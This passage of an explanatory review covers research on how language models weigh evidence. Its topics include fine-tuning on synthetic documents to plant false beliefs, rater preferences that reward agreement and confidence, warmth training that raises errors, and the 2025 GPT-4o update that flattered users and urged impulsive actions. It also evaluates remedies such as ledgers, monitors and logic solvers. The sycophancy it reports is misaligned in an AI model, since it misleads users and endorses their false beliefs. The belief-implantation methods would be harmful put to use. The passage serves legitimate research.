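The quality of the evidence had too little effect on the model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A document labeled as false should not make a claim more probable, and the model could recognize the problem, since it called such documents false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Training on text prediction may explain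 the failure, because it teaches a model to predict a document's words whether or not they are true.

One kind of warning that did work was an instruction, at the start of each training conversation, to pretend that the claim was true. After this training, the model answered truthfully when the instruction was absent. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to play a role. Models might learn from novels in a similar way without coming to believe the plots, but the experiment did not test this.

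The researchers also edited the documents to see which features made them effective. Attributing the invented claims to real, well-known experts and institutions made no difference, and neither did removing all such names. Making the documents more consistent with a single detailed account of the false claim helped a lot, as did stating the claim more directly. Realism mattered much less. Complete documents worked better than the same amount of plain explanatory text.

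These comparisons are the best evidence that text can teach a model to believe a coherent account that lacks good support. The documents were consistent only because they all came from the same invented account, so their agreement was not evidence that it was true. But an edit that makes a document more consistent may also make it repeat the claim more clearly, and none of the edits tested vividness or emotion. The model also saw these documents in a far higher concentration than it would in ordinary training. Belief in a claim typically emerged only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

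Smaller amounts of training data can have some effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

### What human raters prefer

The usual way to train a language model on human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

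In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used data collected by Anthropic to test whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. A model based on these features predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held fixed, raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Raters and the reward model also favored truthful answers.

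Agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by how well supported they were. They used three sets of human choices, including HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma's data. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of most human graders 92% of the time. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

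| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Accurate, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Accurate, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Disputed, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

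In many pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the idea that raters teach models to flatter, since raters' preference for agreeable answers is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion is fair for two of the datasets. But careful raters would prefer the less agreeable answer when the user is wrong, so the last row of the table should be clearly negative. It is only slightly negative in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, it is the largest positive figure in the table.

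Raters also reward confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. Their overall ratings gave too little weight to factual mistakes and contradictions. Because the researchers varied the tone deliberately, it was not a sign of accuracy in the experiment, although confident speakers may well be right more often elsewhere.

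This isolates the effect of tone on raters but doesn't show whether their preference changes models. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes answers more assertive.

### Training for support and warmth

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment that used automated approval instead of the human choices. They chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favor agreement. Claude Opus wrote two sets of grading criteria for each value, one that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The criteria that rewarded supportiveness gave credit for validating users' views and penalized challenging them, though nobody had asked for that.

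A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them using one set of criteria. Training made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Here r is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Because of the division by σ, a slight preference can have a large effect. If three answers score 7 and a more agreeable one scores 8, the agreeable answer has the same advantage as if it had scored 10.

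After 1,000 steps of training, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral criteria. For all 20 values, training on the value produced a higher rate than training on its opposite, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000.

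Only the grading criteria differed, so this experiment isolates the effect of training. It shows that training can make a model habitually produce what a judge prefers, but the effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions. The judge was also a model, so the result applies to human approval only by analogy.

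Training models to sound kind had a larger effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to give warmer answers and compared each with its original version. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the problem was worst when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that warm models were 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 page on the study, most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

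The comparison isolates the effect of the retraining. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the training answers, which were to add empathy, reassurance and a conversational tone while keeping every factual detail the same. If the rewritten answers followed these instructions, the models did not learn their errors from false statements added in the rewriting.

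However, the instructions also asked for answers that validated users' feelings. A model could have extended this to users' beliefs, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from a friendly tone and how much from practice at validating people. The models also learned from rewritten examples, not human ratings, so the experiment supports the hypothesis about human approval only if raters reward the same kind of warmth.

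### The GPT-4o update

Human approval played a direct part in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

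OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard behavior tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

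The episode shows that users can approve of a model even when its developer considers its behavior a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about what caused the behavior. OpenAI compared the model before and after the update, but the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI wrote only that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also published no figures for how much it increased.

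Memory could also plausibly explain part of the change, because it can make a model more agreeable without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To measure the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have to repeat the April training without that reward, changing nothing else, and test both versions with memory off.

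## Tests of ways to reduce the effect

A useful remedy has to reduce the influence of features that aren't evidence while keeping the model responsive to evidence. In the test strip example, it would make the dramatic telling matter less without making the color of the strip matter less. Making a model harder to persuade isn't enough, since a model that rejects every claim would never accept a bad argument either. Researchers have tried changing the model's instructions, the layout of the evidence, the steps the model follows and its training.

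### Warnings and solve-first instructions

The cheapest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. Cai and colleagues tried five such sentences on ten of their model judges, which were again deciding whether answers about images were correct. All the answers came with persuasive explanations, except in the first row of the table:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
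| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no extra sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| "Be conservative about accepting the answer" | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| "Work out your own answer first" | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| "The explanation may bias you" | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| "The explanation may be persuasive" | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| "Summarize the explanation first" | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges about the problem made almost no difference. Asking for caution helped most, but it raised the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by only 6 percentage points. Cai and colleagues describe this as a 25% improvement, which is correct only as a relative increase.

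Two small Gemma models produced about three-quarters of that gain. Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, but also from 9.8% to 24.8% for correct ones. Applying the signal detection formulas to the ten judges' average rates gives a d′ of about 0.5 with or without the request for caution, so the request didn't make the judges noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion was −0.50 with no explanation, −0.95 with one, and −0.79 with an explanation and the request, so the request reversed about a third of the shift toward acceptance.

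Working out an answer first should help more, because it gives the judge something to compare with the proposed answer. It helped Gemini 3 Flash, which rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, and hardly any more correct ones. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge at answering the questions itself, with 74% right. Most of the others got about half right or fewer, so their own answers were a poor check. GPT-5.4 mini, which had written the answers it was judging, improved by little more than a point. A model that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes. The standard format also asked only for a letter, so many of the judges probably had to solve the problem without writing anything down.

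The results were similar when the explanations were ordinary chains of thought, so the effect of these instructions doesn't depend on one style of persuasion. But hiding the explanation worked better on average than any of the instructions. The reported rates imply that judges were right about 58% of the time with no explanation, 54% with one, and 56% with one and a request for caution. Hiding explanations is sensible when a model would write an equally good one for any answer, but it would be a bad policy for a mathematical proof, whose steps the judge can check.

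### Restating and organizing the evidence

A warning to be careful doesn't specify which evidence a model should consider. In the experiment on conflicting observers, several models could identify the observer with the better record but hardly used that record when choosing between accounts. Zhang and colleagues tried to get three Qwen models to use it more by adding a passage just before the final question. The first version of the passage was irrelevant filler, the second restated the relevant facts in a paragraph, and the third listed the same facts in a ledger organized by source. The fourth added a rule for weighing them.

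An invented example shows what a ledger does. A traveler wants to know whether the evening ferry will sail. A harbor clerk, who has been right in seven of eight earlier reports, tells her the captain has canceled it, and a news site repeats the clerk's report. A café owner, who has been right in four of eight, insists the ferry will sail and describes how badly she needs to reach her sister's wedding.

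| Report | Source's record | Claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harbor clerk | Right 7 times in 8 | Canceled | Call from the captain, 3 p.m. |
| 2. News site | Unknown | Canceled | Report 1 |
| 3. Café owner | Right 4 times in 8 | Sailing | Talk with a sailor, 3 p.m. |

If the records reflect the sources' true accuracy, the clerk's report has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the café owner's has a ratio of 1. The news site adds nothing because it only copied the clerk, and the ledger doesn't include the wedding. If the odds were even to start with, the chance that the ferry is canceled is now 7/8, or 87.5%. A reader who mistook the news site for an independent source as accurate as the clerk would multiply 7 by 7 and get 98%.

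The rule told models to consider each source's record, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports were independent, and when the events happened. It also told them not to count repeated reports as corroboration, and not to let the order of the text decide the matter. It did not favor either answer. The table shows how far the models' choices moved, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped the two sources' records:

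| | Original text | Filler | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, but arranging the facts as a ledger made no clear further difference. Adding the rule then gained them 39.2 and 47.2 points. These models seem to have needed to be told that a source's record should count more than they needed a tidier presentation of that record. They still fell about 35 points short of the ideal of 100, which GPT-6 Sol had reached without help.

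The 9-billion-parameter model never used the records, but the rule still improved its judgment. A second report from a separate observation moved its choices by 58.2 points with the rule, compared with 36.2 points with the ledger alone. However, all four additions, including the filler, made this model more sensitive to the order of the text, while they greatly reduced that sensitivity in the larger models.

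The treatment also had a side effect in Qwen3.5-27B. Repeating a report should not change the model's choices, and it hardly did with the original text. With the ledger and rule, however, repetition moved the choices 17 points away from the repeated claim. A note about copied reports had caused a similar overcorrection in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All three models still followed a trusted record every time it settled the question, with or without the additions. In the 80 scenarios written in a more natural style, the two larger models already moved 35 points with the ledger alone. The rule added only 29 and 26 points, bringing them to about the same level as in the full set. All three models came from one family and answered without reasoning, and the scenarios concerned dull matters such as where someone had stored a binder. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ledger would keep an emotionally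 moving story from swaying a model's answer.

Preparing the ledger is the main difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' ledgers were correct because a program generated them from the full facts of the invented scenarios. With real documents, a person or a model has to find out that the news site copied the clerk, and a ledger that omits this will make the error look more authoritative. A ledger can also leave out evidence that fits none of its columns, such as the café owner seeing passengers board. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original text in the prompt.

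### Checking support before judging the claim

A model can misjudge what evidence supports even when the evidence is well organized. After their experiment with misleading feeds of true posts, Hu and colleagues built the Grounded Monitor to check this support separately. Before the main model judges a claim, GPT-4.1 mini classifies each post in the feed by whether it establishes the claim, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant.

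One claim was that several attackers had coordinated the 2014 Ottawa shooting. A post saying that police had confirmed this would establish the claim, if the post was accurate. A post saying that people had heard gunfire in two places within minutes would only suggest it. The monitor then calculates how strongly the whole feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (establishing posts + suggestive posts − opposing posts) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

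It limits the result to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. A feed with four suggestive posts, one opposing post and two irrelevant posts has a promotion of 3/4, which sets off the alarm. Replacing one of the suggestive posts with an official confirmation would leave promotion at 3/4 but prevent the alarm.

When the alarm goes off, the main model receives a notice that the posts are consistent with the claim but don't establish it, with an instruction to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" in such a case. Hu and colleagues tested this with four open models on feeds about 158 rumors and 80 true claims. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones and regenerated the feeds, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

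These gains are hard to attribute to the monitor alone, because the models could answer "uncertain" only in the version with the monitor. The scoring also favored caution, since it counted "uncertain" as correct for every rumor and wrong for every true claim. A model that never accepted a claim would score 158/238, or 66.4%. When the monitor was used, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% with the invented names and lower with the real names. A fair comparison would give models the "uncertain" option without the warning.

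The monitor found an establishing post in only 38.8% of the feeds about true claims. The average promotion across all of these feeds was 0.889, so at most 22% of them can have scored below 0.5. The alarm must therefore have gone off for between 39% and 61% of the true claims. Some of these alarms were probably justified. The feeds were designed to suggest a claim without stating it as fact, so a careful reader might also have withheld judgment. Scoring alarms by whether the claim was true counts even the justified ones as errors.

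Other alarms come from a real defect in the monitor, which judges posts one at a time and so can't recognize a claim that only several posts together establish. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane that descended rapidly. One post reports its altitude, and another reports a much lower altitude a few minutes later. Together the posts establish the descent, as long as they concern the same plane, but the monitor would label each one as suggestive and raise an alarm.

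The monitor also treats partial support as no support. Suppose three independent posts are each three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Their combined likelihood ratio is 27, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%. The monitor would issue the same warning for these posts as for a feed of empty hints. Of the remedies tested, the monitor discards the most real evidence. Hu and colleagues propose an extended version that would identify the premises a conclusion needs, link each to a post and check the steps between them.

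The monitor needs one extra model call for each post, and someone has to specify the claim in advance. In another test, it raised an alarm for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. Telling these feeds apart was much easier than telling supported claims from unsupported ones, because the ordinary feeds had not been written to promote the rumor and most of their posts had little to do with it.

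### Translating arguments into logic

Software can check logical arguments exactly, provided that someone translates them correctly. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LogicGuide, an early tool of this kind. A model writes the premises in a formal notation. A theorem-proving program then lists every statement that follows from them in one step, and the model has to choose its next inference from the list. If the premises are that Sam is a dog and that every dog is a mammal, the list includes "Sam is a mammal" but not "Sam is friendly", even if that is plausible.

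Without the tool, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B tended to call syllogisms with believable conclusions valid whether or not they were. With it, the two GPT models judged validity almost perfectly, whether the conclusions were believable, unbelievable or nonsensical. LLaMA 13B was right only 60% to 77% of the time because it often mistranslated the premises, for example by turning "some X are Y" into "X implies Y". All three models are long out of date, but the results show that the tool's benefit depends on how accurately the model translates the premises.

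A model's beliefs could still interfere after it made a correct inference. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the premises to derive that a snake named Sam was a sheep. It then stopped because this contradicted the fact that Sam was a snake. Stopping was the wrong response in the test, though it would be reasonable in ordinary life.

With LogicGuide, translation errors tended to leave the model with nothing to infer, and only 1.6% of the solutions formally derived a wrong answer. When models had no inferences left to make, they declined to answer 78% of the time. In a test of validity, however, failing to derive the conclusion counts as a verdict of "invalid", so a translation error can cause a valid argument to be rejected. This is why Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver, used on its own in the SemEval task, rejected about half of the valid arguments.

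They got better results by using the solver only to settle close votes. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each of 960 syllogisms, and the solver decided the 76 cases in which the vote was three to two. It overturned the majority 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11, and average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. In all 11 mistakes, the solver rejected a valid argument. One of these arguments began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. The double negative led to a mistranslation, and the solver correctly judged the mistranslated argument to be invalid.

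Akinfaderin and Diallo also report that the solver reduced the content effect from 3.39 to 2.85. These figures are averages over five test groups of 192 syllogisms. The formula that Kartáč and colleagues derived gives an expected content effect of about 4 for an unbiased system with the same accuracy in groups of that size. The voting models may therefore have had no measurable bias for the solver to remove.

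The lookup table that Fu and colleagues used to get a perfect score in the contest can cover all 256 possible forms of syllogism, and it takes little computation once the form is known. But it can't be used for arguments with other structures or to weigh evidence that falls short of proof. LogicGuide is more flexible. On 60 new problems about which calendar actions were permitted or required, it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61.6% to 80.0%. Poesia and colleagues still expected it to work less well on ordinary language, which is often ambiguous.

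Ignoring plausibility does no harm when checking validity, but it can make the translation less accurate. "All that glitters is not gold" could mean that nothing glittering is gold or that some glittering things aren't. Readers choose the second meaning because they know that gold glitters, and a translator that ignored this knowledge could easily choose the first. Plausibility is also still the right guide to whether the premises are true, which no solver can determine from their form.

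### Training on abstract and invented terms

Solvers and monitors add work to every question, while fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, requires most of its work at the start. The examples can be arguments about X and Y, or about invented creatures such as wumpuses. The model has no prior information about these subjects, so it can find the right answer only from the argument's form.

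Li, Yang and colleagues included some abstract examples of this kind in the training data for their SemEval system. The system had a content effect of 2.15. An unbiased system with the same accuracy would be expected to show about 3.1 by chance, so this score is not evidence of remaining bias. The score alone doesn't show how much the abstract examples contributed, because the other training examples also taught the system to judge syllogisms.

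Poesia and colleagues provide better evidence about which solutions a model should learn from. They had LLaMA 13B attempt 200 problems, some about real categories and some about invented ones, and then trained it on its own successful solutions. Every problem had a true-or-false answer, so the model could reason badly and still guess the right answer. Training on all the right-answer solutions produced without LogicGuide brought no meaningful improvement. Training only on solutions whose reasoning LogicGuide had certified raised accuracy on new problems from 72% to as much as 86%.

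The training also helped with problems in ordinary language. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to artificial logic problems and tested it on questions from exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It answered 65% correctly when the training solutions had used LogicGuide, 58.3% when they had not, and 52.5% with no extra training. The model did not use LogicGuide on the exam questions, so the improvement came from what it had learned in training. But the researchers reported overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model had become less likely to choose believable wrong answers.

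It also doesn't show whether the model still used plausibility where it should. A prompt or a solver can be left out when the question is not about validity, but fine-tuning stays with the model. Steering models to do better on syllogisms made one of them, Gemma 2 9B, worse at noticing when an inference conflicted with the facts, and fine-tuning could do the same. Training on pairs of questions about the same argument, one about whether the conclusion follows and the other about whether it is true, could limit the damage. For the argument that whales walk because all mammals do, the model would have to answer yes to the first question and no to the second.
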